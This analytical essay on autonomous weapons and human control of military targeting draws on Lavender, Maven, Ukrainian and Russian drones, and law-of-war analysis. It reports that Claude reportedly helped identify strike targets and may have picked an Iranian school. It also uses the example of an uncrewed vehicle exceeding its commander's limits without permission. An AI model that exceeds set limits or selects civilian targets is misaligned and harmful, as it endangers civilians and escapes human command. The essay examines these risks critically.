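The best-known cases of people approving machine-proposed targets involve decision-support systems. One is Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to the news outlet +972 Magazine, identified people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) summarises the outlet's reporting that Lavender generated tens of thousands of names and that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each before a strike, often checking only that the target was male. One officer described his role as a rubber stamp.

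Checking 10,000 names at 20 seconds each takes one person about 56 hours. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, who wrote that only around 90 per cent of the targets identified were legitimate. If that is right, a list of 10,000 names would wrongly include about 1,000 people, and a check of the target's sex would miss nearly all the men among them.

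The Israeli military disputed this account in April 2024. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, also think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision came before any officer saw a name, and longer reviews would not have changed it. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the military's records.

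Less is known about approval times in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed 20 people, Kahn and colleagues report, while the older cell relied on more than 2,000 support staff. In the Iran campaign, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Human Rights Watch says these forces reportedly used Maven with Anthropic's Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions.

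The Pentagon does not appear to have published how long its officers spent on each target. It said in June that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but that could be true whether officers spent twenty seconds or twenty minutes on each one.

The evidence about errors is also poor. Küsters and Conradie write that it appears "increasingly certain" that Claude identified an Iranian elementary school as a target on the first day of the war. Iranian media reported 175 deaths there. But AI's role in the strike remains unproven. Küsters and Conradie cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is more worrying.

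Their broader argument is more convincing. They point out that both armed forces required human approval, but that time pressure, opaque software and weak accountability could still make it a formality. They mainly blame the institutions, which could have organised the reviews differently.

A headquarters planning air strikes largely chooses its own pace, unlike a crew under missile attack. Human Rights Watch argues that an army should not create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions. Reviewing 1,000 proposed targets a day for five minutes each would take about 83 hours of work, or eleven people on eight-hour shifts. At an hour per target, it would take 125 people. Both numbers are far fewer than the support staff that Maven can replace. An army may reasonably want a faster procedure for targets that would escape during a longer review, such as mobile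 missile launchers, but that would not justify using the same procedure for a building or a man asleep at home.

### What would help

Americans for Responsible Innovation defends its proposed five-second minimum with research on how quickly people understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. The group writes that people cannot form even a minimal picture of what is happening in less than roughly three seconds, and that the benefit of extra time levels off after about seven. But it also writes that the difference between manual and automatic operation becomes meaningless in engagements of ten seconds or less, as with Patriot, which would make five seconds too short.

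The rule would also do little in the cases above. Spending five seconds on each of twenty drones would take 100 seconds, and the crew has only 40, which shows why the proposal excludes urgent defence. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, four times what the rule would require. A better argument for the rule is that it would make human approval the default, and Congress would hear about any waiver.

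No amount of training lets one person examine twenty drones in 40 seconds, but training can address other problems. It might well have prevented the second Patriot accident, since the director needed to know what his order would do. It may also explain some of the cadets' advantage.

The design of the software may matter as much. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best methods make people check a system's output independently, and that simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust. An army could require officers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. It could also add known false targets to the list and measure how many each officer catches, much as airports show baggage screeners fake images of weapons. Either practice would give commanders evidence of whether officers were reviewing the targets. A high approval rate alone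 would not show this, because it could also result from excellent software.

Limits on where and how long a weapon operates do not require anyone to react quickly. In his JURIST article, Elliot Winter supports a defined area of operation and fixed mission parameters, but would also keep the weapon under an operator's direct control at all times. Direct control would rule out automatic defence against the twenty drones. It would help with a munition over a town only if the operator had few other munitions to watch.

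A perimeter and a time limit work even when the operator is busy. They lengthen the neglect time in the fan-out formula, because less can go wrong while nobody is looking. But they offer little protection if the commander misjudged the area.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues accept that people will often be too slow and propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They take the idea from mission command, a military tradition with Prussian roots in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and leave subordinates to decide how. A person would set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk before the mission, and the machine would then act within them on its own. The philosopher Kate Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 with a somewhat different model, comparing a commander's instructions to the advance directives that patients write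 about their medical care.

The proposal describes fast weapons accurately, since the captain who switches on a ship's gun exercises command in this sense. But Hepworth and colleagues exaggerate the contrast with meaningful human control. They say meaningful human control assumes micromanagement, although their own definition of it does not require an operator to steer the machine. The philosophical account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also lets people exercise control through decisions they make well before a strike. The difference is that meaningful human control, as Hepworth and colleagues define it, requires that someone can intervene during the mission, while command relies on earlier instructions and the whole unit's accountability.

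Much then depends on whether a machine can follow those instructions as a good subordinate would. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. They also say that designers have not yet worked out how to give a machine constraints that reflect a commander's legal and ethical ones, or how to verify that it follows them. A weapon's software may be unable to recognise that the people inside a building are surrendering, or to refuse an unlawful order, as a soldier sent to clear the building could.

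Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with an example that they present as a success, but it also shows the danger. An uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, and its commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without permission, and the commander approves it afterwards. This is sensible for an ambulance, but a munition that acted the same way might follow a target 7 per cent beyond its permitted area and into a village, and nobody could approve or refuse the strike until it was over. If commanders are to make their decisions before launch, the weapon must not be able to relax the limits they set on area, time and type of target.

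## What changes when the radio link is cut

Drones in Ukraine constantly lose contact with their pilots. Pavlov and Hunder, reporting for Reuters in November 2025, described signal jamming as ubiquitous along the front. Russia and Ukraine build several million drones a year, and countless drones have crashed short of their targets because interference cut their link to the pilot.

Jamming is the strongest military reason for autonomy, because a rule that requires a person's approval at the moment of attack also requires a working link at that moment. Suppose a pilot is steering a drone towards a howitzer, and the video turns to static when the drone is still two kilometres away. If the drone can strike only on the pilot's command, jamming has stopped the attack. If it can attack on its own under human supervision, the supervisor can no longer abort the attack, so a weapon designed to have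 a human on the loop is operating with the human out of the loop.

Losing the radio link explains why a drone may need to finish an attack without its pilot, but not why software should choose the target. Some resistance to jamming doesn't involve the pilot's link, because jammers also block satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) relays the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of one remedy. The drone's camera scans roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software compares them with stored satellite images to work out where the drone is. This replaces GPS without affecting who picks the target. Outlook India (2026) also notes that a drone can resist jamming and still need an operator to approve its target.

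### Following a target or searching for one

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the video, then marks it. The software stores what the marked object looks like, finds the best match in each new frame and steers towards it. The camera and the computer are on board, so the drone can keep following the object after the link fails.

In an area search, operators load a location and a list of object types before launch. The drone flies there, and software trained on labelled images compares the camera footage with the list. When an object matches closely enough, the drone dives at it.

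Drones also differ greatly in how long they fly without human control. One Ukrainian guidance package steers the drone for the last 500 metres, according to Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology. At 60 kilometres an hour, that takes 30 seconds. A civilian could walk into the blast area in that time and nobody could call off the attack, but a pilot saw the place half a minute earlier. A drone that searches at the same speed for half an hour covers 30 kilometres that its operators may never have seen.

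Under the American directive, the first drone is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. It also falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon if the pilot chose that specific object. The second drone is autonomous under both definitions. On the chair's reading of the September 2026 text from Geneva, the first drone would count as autonomous if it could also search by itself.

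Some software falls between the two. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his system had been trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. If he set a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, he said, the system would adjust to the car. If there are two cars, the software may determine which one the drone hits.

The first widely discussed report of drones that find their own targets was a UN panel's account of the Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020, which the drone's maker disputes. The panel said the drones had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted that it was unclear whether the drones had killed anyone while operating this way. The panel described how the drones were programmed, which does not establish what happened in any particular attack.

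### The tank strike of November 2025

Mex also described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without the AI-assisted guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it". The public evidence for the strike is mainly his own account.

McAuliffe later wrote that the drone struck the tank after its communications link had failed. Pavlov and Hunder explain that drones of this type can continue towards a target after the pilot loses contact, but they do not say that this one had to do so.

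There is better evidence that the technology works. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video, intercepted by Russian forces, from a Ukrainian drone that locked on to a tank and carried on despite losing its signal. The Decoder's *Ukraine conflict* recounts an earlier attack in which a person flew the drone close to a tank before jamming cut the link. A person had apparently chosen the tank in each attack, so although these cases illustrate the military value of terminal guidance, they are poor examples of a machine deciding what to attack.

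### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small Russian loitering munition with a warhead of about three kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published its findings about the drone in June 2025, four months after the V2U's first known use in combat. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports the directorate's claim that the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence".

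The recovered parts fit that claim. They include a good camera, a drive for storing terrain images, and a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run image recognition. But the directorate also found a mobile-network router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, through which a pilot could fly the drone by video. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* likewise lists a two-way mobile data channel. The drone could therefore have attacked with or without a person choosing the target.

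*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reaches a firmer conclusion. Citing Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us, it says they lack the components an operator would need to control them, and judges that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. McAuliffe's account may explain the conflict, since she writes that variants from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. If Russia removed the router from later batches, the evidence of autonomy is much stronger for those than for the drones of early 2025.

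The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, reported that seven of them formed a circle before diving, using colours painted on their wings to recognise one another. He said they had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. The painted wings are evidence that the drones coordinated, but not of whether software or a person chose the market. Long War Journal adds that even if the software did choose, it may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones, or its programmers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides often drive them.

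### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a test from two years earlier, based on a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), he said ten drones cut their own communications link near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The reports of autonomous killings near Bakhmut seem to be based on this one test.

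If the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, according to New Scientist's summary, this was a clear case of area search, used against people. But no wreckage, video or flight log appears to be public, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. McAuliffe doubts that the drones chose their targets, because some reports describe them as pre-programmed. Pre-programmed drones could still have chosen their targets if the programme contained the boundaries of a search area, rather than the coordinates of a trench that a person had picked.

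Kokhanovskyy works in an industry that sells such technology, so he could benefit from the publicity. But he was describing something that Ukraine's rules forbid, since the defence ministry's guidelines require a person to verify a target before the final approach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, officials who appeared with him indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

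Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested drones in Crimea that select targets without communicating with a pilot. McAuliffe writes that the drones are not in mass production, and nobody has reported deaths from the tests.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is the Russian strike of 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The main source is a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

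According to those sources, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, which The Insider attributes to its failure to get round a building near the station. Three bystanders died, but the software had not selected them or anyone else as a target.

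Later accounts disagree about how autonomous the drone was. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded the drone was guided fully autonomously. McAuliffe calls it "partial autonomy". As the Geneva conference opened in November, WGCU still described AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine as remotely controlled by humans, which is hard to reconcile with a drone that had no antenna.

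McAuliffe's label fits Kramer's account best. The software was looking for a class of object and nobody had selected the individual tank, so the drone looks autonomous under the ICRC's definition and probably under the American one. It could be called semi-autonomous on the argument that the station was the target, and that picking a tank within it was like a missile picking a spot on a ship. But if the drone had strayed to the next petrol station, it might have attacked the tanks there. It still seems to have had far less discretion than the ten drones Kokhanovskyy described.

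A pilot watching by video might have steered round the wall or broken off the attack. But a person also chose the petrol station. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones on fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as on military recruitment centres. WGCU reports that Ukrainian civilians feel "hunted" by remotely piloted drones. A working link lets an operator spare civilians, but it does not protect them from an operator who intends to hit them.

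### Why wreckage rarely settles who chose

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is unusually good because several of the drones failed to explode and the computer from the attack was not encrypted. Each finding listed in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) supports the Ukrainian conclusion, but most could also be explained another way.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for contact with an operator | Nobody steered the drone by radio | A drone flying to stored coordinates needs no antenna either |
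| No radio signals from the group of about six drones | No pilot was watching live video by radio | Someone may have picked the exact target before launch |
| Nvidia computer | The drone could run image recognition | Navigation by camera and terminal guidance need a computer too |
| Stored images of terrain | The drone could find its way without GPS | Who chose what to hit |
| Code listing types of target | The software could recognise and attack propane tanks | Whether it did so on this flight |

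Kateryna Bondar, an expert at CSIS, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code seems to be better proof, because the module appears in many weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports it in both the V2U and a version of the Shahed. The module costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia told Kramer that it is a consumer-grade product the company does not sell in Russia, though resellers stock it.

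Together, the findings make a fairly strong case that software picked the final target, but they come from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the debris of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that both contained its computer, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not confirmed anything. If Ukraine gave outside experts a copy of the recovered software, they could test the claim further by running it on video of the approach to the station and seeing what it selected.

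Most attacks will leave less to examine, because a warhead that works destroys much of the computer. As drones get better at working without a pilot, there will also be fewer records of whether a pilot was in control. According to Small Wars Journal, a weapon without a data link may leave no operator's log or video feed, which makes it harder to establish what happened and easier for a government to deny it.

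### How common these strikes are

Strikes in which software chose the target appear to be rare. McAuliffe says that no reliable numbers exist but that, according to reports, only a small share of the millions of drones both sides have used had AI guidance of any kind. By late 2025, Ukraine had installed terminal guidance in thousands of drones, but a person picks their targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target.

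Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day, or at most about 1,500 a month. Kramarenko reports in *Syrsky summarised the results of the strikes against the enemy in June* that Ukraine's commander-in-chief claimed more than 437,000 drone missions in June 2026 alone. Even if every V2U had chosen its own target, a month of them would equal about a third of one per cent of that figure. The numbers come from different armies a year apart, so they show only the order of magnitude.

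Fully autonomous drones may not stay rare. The computer is cheap, and once the software works, an army can copy it onto thousands of drones. McAuliffe thinks a battlefield with thousands of fully autonomous drones operating at once is plausible within a few years.

### Keeping a person in the decision

An army that wants people to choose targets despite jamming has several options, the simplest of which is a cable. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, and no jammer can interrupt it. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second. But the spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. Its length also limits the range, commonly to a few tens of kilometres at most, which rules out targets such as an airfield 500 kilometres away. The pilot must also stay fairly close to the front, where, as Kramer notes, drone pilots have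 become prime targets.

Over longer distances, engineers can make the radio link harder to jam. The radio can change frequency many times a second, use an antenna that receives from only one direction, or pass its signal through relays. Russia has linked some of its Shaheds in a mesh, in which drones pass signals to one another, so that an operator can steer towards a moving target deep inside Ukraine. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that some analysts suspect Russian agents of hiding relay stations on the ground to strengthen the network, while a long chain of relay drones would be far more complex. The enemy can also find and destroy relays. A drone that connects through a SIM card keeps its link only while the other side's mobile network carries its traffic. None of these methods guarantees that a pilot will be connected when the drone arrives.

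Engineers can instead program the drone to abandon its attack if the link fails, and then climb to look for a signal, fly home or destroy itself. This is the safest choice for civilians near the target, and a human must still approve any strike. But it also makes jamming worthwhile, because the enemy can stop an attack by cutting the link. To fly home, the drone needs navigation that works without GPS, and soldiers may not want an armed drone returning to them. If it destroys itself, the army loses the drone, and debris falling on a town could injure bystanders.

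The most promising option is to have a person approve one target before the link fails and let the drone finish that attack. Outlook India describes Ukrainian interceptors that work this way against Shaheds. The operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor completes it by itself. If the target is a bridge or a parked aircraft, the person can approve it before launch.

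Moving targets are harder, because the pilot has to see them before jamming starts. If the software can lock on only from 500 metres and the video fails at two kilometres, the pilot can't approve the target. Locking on from three kilometres would let the pilot approve it, but nobody could call off the attack once the link failed. At 60 kilometres an hour, the drone would take three minutes to reach the target. In that time, a targeted truck could drive into a crowded street, or the software could lose it behind a building and lock on to a similar one.

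An army could combine these methods by having a drone continue if it loses its link after a person has approved a target, and turn back or disarm if it loses the link earlier. The Ukrainian guidelines are compatible with this rule, but Russia's official idea of human control would not require it. McAuliffe writes that Russia considers a weapon to be under human control if people can set its parameters or deactivate it, so a drone that searched a programmed area with nobody watching could meet that definition.

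The combined rule would still forbid some attacks that an army has good military reasons to want. A rocket launcher that moves every hour, far behind a belt of jammers, may never appear on anyone's screen in time. Only a drone that searches on its own would be likely to find it, unless the army sent a crewed aircraft or got a fresh position from another source. Even if every radio link worked perfectly, a drone that needs no pilot would still keep pilots out of danger and let an army launch more drones than it has people to fly them.

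## Whether machine targeting can satisfy the law of war

A munition that searches behind a belt of jammers may be the only weapon that can find a rocket launcher in time. Military need does not make it lawful, but the law of war does not forbid it outright either. The legal scholar Tim McFarland, whom JURIST quotes, sees no rules that necessarily preclude "a degree of reliance on machines". But the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require attackers to make certain judgements. If a weapon chooses its own target, people must make most of those judgements before launch, and the judgements must still be correct when it strikes. They are fairly easy to get right for a tank in open desert, difficult for a lorry in a town, and most difficult for a soldier who is surrendering.

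### Distinction

A tank is a military objective by nature and will almost certainly remain one two hours after launch. Its shape, heat and engine noise differ from those of civilian vehicles, and open desert contains little else that could be mistaken for it. The ICRC gives a similar example at sea, where a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to attack a type of submarine. The remaining problems are mostly technical, such as whether the sensors work at night and how they react to decoys. But a crew might climb out and surrender beside their tank. The tank would still be a lawful target, but a target profile that describes only the tank does not account for the crew beside it.

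A lorry's legal status depends on its use. Soldiers may attack one carrying shells to the front but not one carrying flour to a bakery, though the two loads look alike under a tarpaulin. When in doubt, parties to Additional Protocol I must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian. An analyst can resolve the doubt by, for example, watching soldiers load the lorry at an ammunition depot and following it into town. A munition without that history can only search for a particular model of lorry. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, even if the same weapon would be lawful elsewhere.

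The law of war prohibits attacking soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but they may still have the uniform and rifle that made them lawful targets seconds earlier. There is no agreed gesture of surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down his rifle may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier might lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. The ICRC also says that using weapons that can't recognise surrender or incapacity, especially in swarms, could violate the separate prohibition on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

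The difficulty rises because the tank's legal status depends on what it is, the lorry's on how people are using it, and the soldier's on his intentions or physical condition. Sensors can measure the tank's features well but reveal little about the soldier's intentions.

Munitions that seek out individuals differ from artillery, which the law permits even though nobody can surrender to a shell. An officer who orders a barrage fires at a position that he believes the enemy is defending, and he must stop if he learns that the defenders have given up. A munition that seeks out individuals may still find them after they have left the position, including those who walk out with their hands raised.

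### Proportionality

Even when the target is lawful, the attacker must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. This is simple for the desert tank, which has no civilians near it. In the town, both can change between launch and strike. Suppose the lorry really is carrying shells. Destroying it on an empty road at dawn may endanger nobody, but destroying it at noon beside a bakery queue could kill a dozen people. A camera could detect the people in the queue but not the families inside nearby buildings. The attacker must also count indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable, such as the loss of a hospital's water supply if the explosion breaks a main.

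A sensor is even less able to measure military advantage. Destroying a lorry-load of shells may bring a large advantage on the eve of an assault and almost none once the garrison waiting for them has surrendered. The ICRC accepts that attackers may sometimes assess the advantage of several strikes together. If an air force sends munitions against several radars to open a path through one air-defence system, each strike's advantage depends partly on the others. But the combined attack must be a finite event with defined limits, so a commander cannot justify striking every lorry by citing the advantage of winning the war.

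A commander can deal with some of this by weighing the harm cautiously in advance. The munition could, for example, abort its attack whenever its camera detects anyone within 50 metres. The commander would already have decided that no lorry in the area is worth a civilian's life, so the software would only have to detect people. This could work on an open road, but it offers little protection beside an apartment block.

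For the surrendering soldier there is nothing to weigh. The law forbids attacking him whatever the advantage.

### Precautions

Besides verification and cancellation, the rule of precautions requires an army to choose weapons that reduce the danger to civilians as far as feasible, and to give a warning when circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The ICRC argues that an army cannot excuse itself from a precaution because the weapon it chose made the precaution impossible. If a remotely piloted drone could hit the lorry after someone has watched the street for a minute, the law may require the army to use the drone. If the army is choosing between two autonomous munitions, it may have to use the one it can recall. A timer that disarms the munition is useful, but does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

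If jamming prevents any piloted drone from reaching the lorry and the alternative is an artillery barrage on the whole street, the autonomous munition might be the more careful choice. But the army can also hold its fire, and must do so if the expected civilian harm is excessive or if it has no good reason to believe the lorry is military.

The most important precaution for a surrendering soldier is the ability to cancel the attack at the last second, but nobody can do that if the munition has lost its communications link.

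### Why an accurate recogniser can choose the wrong targets

Suppose a group of munitions scans 10,000 vehicles in and around a town, of which 100 are military. Their software recognises 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others as military.

- Correct targets: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Wrong targets: 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

The software would select 194 vehicles, and 51 per cent of them would be civilian. Yet it would classify 9,896 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99 per cent. There are 99 civilian vehicles for every military one, so the 1 per cent of civilian vehicles that the software misclassifies outnumber the military vehicles that it finds. Statisticians call the military share of all the vehicles the base rate.

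Limits on area and target type change the result dramatically. The figures below are invented, like those above.

| Mission | Vehicles scanned | Military | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Correct targets | Wrong targets | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town and surroundings | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| Whole province | 100,000 | 100 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 91% |
| Road where intelligence has located a convoy | 200 | 100 | 1% | 95 | 1 | 1% |
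| Town, but only tanks | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 1 | 1% |
| Town, with a stricter match | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 70 | 10 | 12% |

A smaller area helps if it leaves out more civilian vehicles than military ones. To choose such an area, the army needs to know roughly where the enemy is, so people have already done part of the selecting. Restricting the target type helps because few civilian vehicles look like tanks. Requiring a closer match also reduces errors, but the munitions then miss 30 military vehicles instead of five, and a commander under pressure may be tempted to relax the setting.

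The problem is much worse when the targets are people. In a town with 49,900 civilians and 100 fighters, the same error rates would produce 95 correct targets and 499 wrong ones. The army also could not switch to a more distinctive type of target, as it can from lorries to tanks. The calculation overstates the software's performance, because it would count a surrendering soldier as a correctly recognised soldier.

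The law of war does not specify an acceptable error rate. A pilot who reasonably mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier has not committed a war crime, and defenders of autonomous weapons can ask why software should meet a higher standard. But a commander who knows these figures and sends the munitions over the town expects about half the strikes to hit civilian vehicles, so those hits would be foreseen results of the order rather than honest mistakes.

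One wrong strike in 96 is harder to judge. The ICRC requires every possible strike to comply with the law. That makes it hard to defend the error as incidental harm, like damage from a shell that lands wide, because the weapon would have attacked the civilian vehicle itself. No weapon could meet a literal demand for zero errors, however, so states would still have to agree on how much certainty is reasonable.

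### Could machines kill fewer civilians than soldiers do?

An error rate of 1 per cent would look much better if soldiers did worse. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that machines could eventually obey the law of war more reliably than people. He gave six reasons:

1. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target.
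2. It can carry sensors that are better than human eyes and ears.
3. Its designers can leave out fear and anger.
4. It need not distort new information to fit what it already expects, which he thinks contributed to the shooting down of the Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes.
5. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person.
6. A robot serving beside soldiers could report their crimes, and its presence might deter them.

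The point about self-protection is the most persuasive. If a car speeds toward a checkpoint and ignores a signal to stop, a frightened soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber, and may kill a family whose brakes have failed. A robot could let the car reach the barrier, because at worst the army would lose a robot. It could also wait to see whether an enemy soldier puts down his rifle. But some weapons cannot wait long, such as a loitering munition with two minutes of battery left.

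As evidence of how human troops behave, Arkin relied heavily on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily, and 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

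Arkin (2015) wanted to confine autonomous weapons to specialised missions, to use them in wars between states rather than against insurgents, and to let people override them. He also supported a moratorium on developing and deploying them until researchers had shown that the weapons could save civilians. If they could, he thought armies might have a moral duty to use them, and he compared this to Human Rights Watch's position on precision-guided munitions in cities. The rule of precautions would support his argument, since it requires attackers to consider which available weapon endangers civilians least.

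But the missions Arkin suggested include clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone, all of which can involve attacking people. A robot that enters a room might find a gunman, a hiding family or a man with his hands raised. He listed telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" researchers had yet to solve, along with putting the law into a form that machines can use and making clear who is responsible.

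Arkin's evidence that soldiers behave badly is also much stronger than his evidence that machines would behave well. Some of it even counts against machines. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War, only 15 per cent of whom had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned this research, but if the figure is roughly right, reluctance to kill has saved many lives, and a machine would have no such reluctance. Arkin also names revenge, ethnic cleansing and the punishment of populations as motives for killing civilians, and says that such thinking is alien to AI. But the officials who write a target profile can have these motives, and their weapon would carry out an order that a soldier might refuse.

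More recent evidence is mixed. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe how fatigue, distress and overload, to which AI is immune, slow drone pilots' reactions and lead to errors. The Vincennes case also gives Arkin some support, because the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. But automated tracking contributed to the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq, and neither fear nor anger played a part when the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three bystanders. Software can also inherit prejudice. A Palestinian submission to the Geneva expert group, quoted by JURIST, warned that a system might associate "all military-aged males with combatancy". An army can copy a prejudiced target profile onto thousands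 of drones, so the profile can affect far more people than a prejudiced soldier at one checkpoint.

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* claims that military AI often increases the risks to civilians. One reason could be that AI helps armies carry out more strikes. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that AI-assisted systems helped achieve that pace. If software halved the share of strikes that wrongly hit civilians but an army carried out three times as many strikes, wrongful strikes would rise by half.

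None of these cases compares machines with soldiers who faced the same decisions. Researchers could make that comparison by showing both the same recordings, some of them of surrenders and of civilians holding tools that look like weapons, and counting how often each would have fired unlawfully. Until machines do better than soldiers in such tests, Arkin's argument supports research and his own moratorium more than it supports deployment.

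### What reviews and field tests can establish

Before an army adopts a weapon, legal reviewers assess whether its normal or expected use would break the law. They could approve a munition for use against tanks in open desert and forbid its use against lorries in towns. They cannot certify that future attacks will be lawful, because they do not know who will be on the road at the time. The government that wants the weapon also reviews it, usually in secret. The ICRC considers reviews essential but not a substitute for agreed international limits, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires.

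UNIDIR's *Field manual multi domain scenario catalogue* (2026) sets out realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions about legal compliance for each. Reviewers can use the scenarios to find cases that designers forgot, but they need tests to measure error rates.

Tests can measure how often software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, but it takes many tests to show that the rate is low. Suppose engineers show the software 300 different civilian vehicles and it flags none. If the true rate of false alarms were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The engineers can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But a 1 per cent rate was enough to make half the targets over the town wrong. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below the 0.01 per cent assumed for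 tanks, they would need to test about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm.

Those vehicles must also resemble what the weapon will meet in war, including burnt-out cars, overloaded pickups and vans seen through smoke. Thirty thousand pictures of one parked van would prove almost nothing about how the weapon will perform there. When the Geneva draft of July 2026 included requirements for testing in realistic and variable environments, the ICRC called them essential. But an enemy will keep looking for conditions that the testers did not try. Test scores also cannot establish the military advantage of destroying a particular lorry at a particular time.

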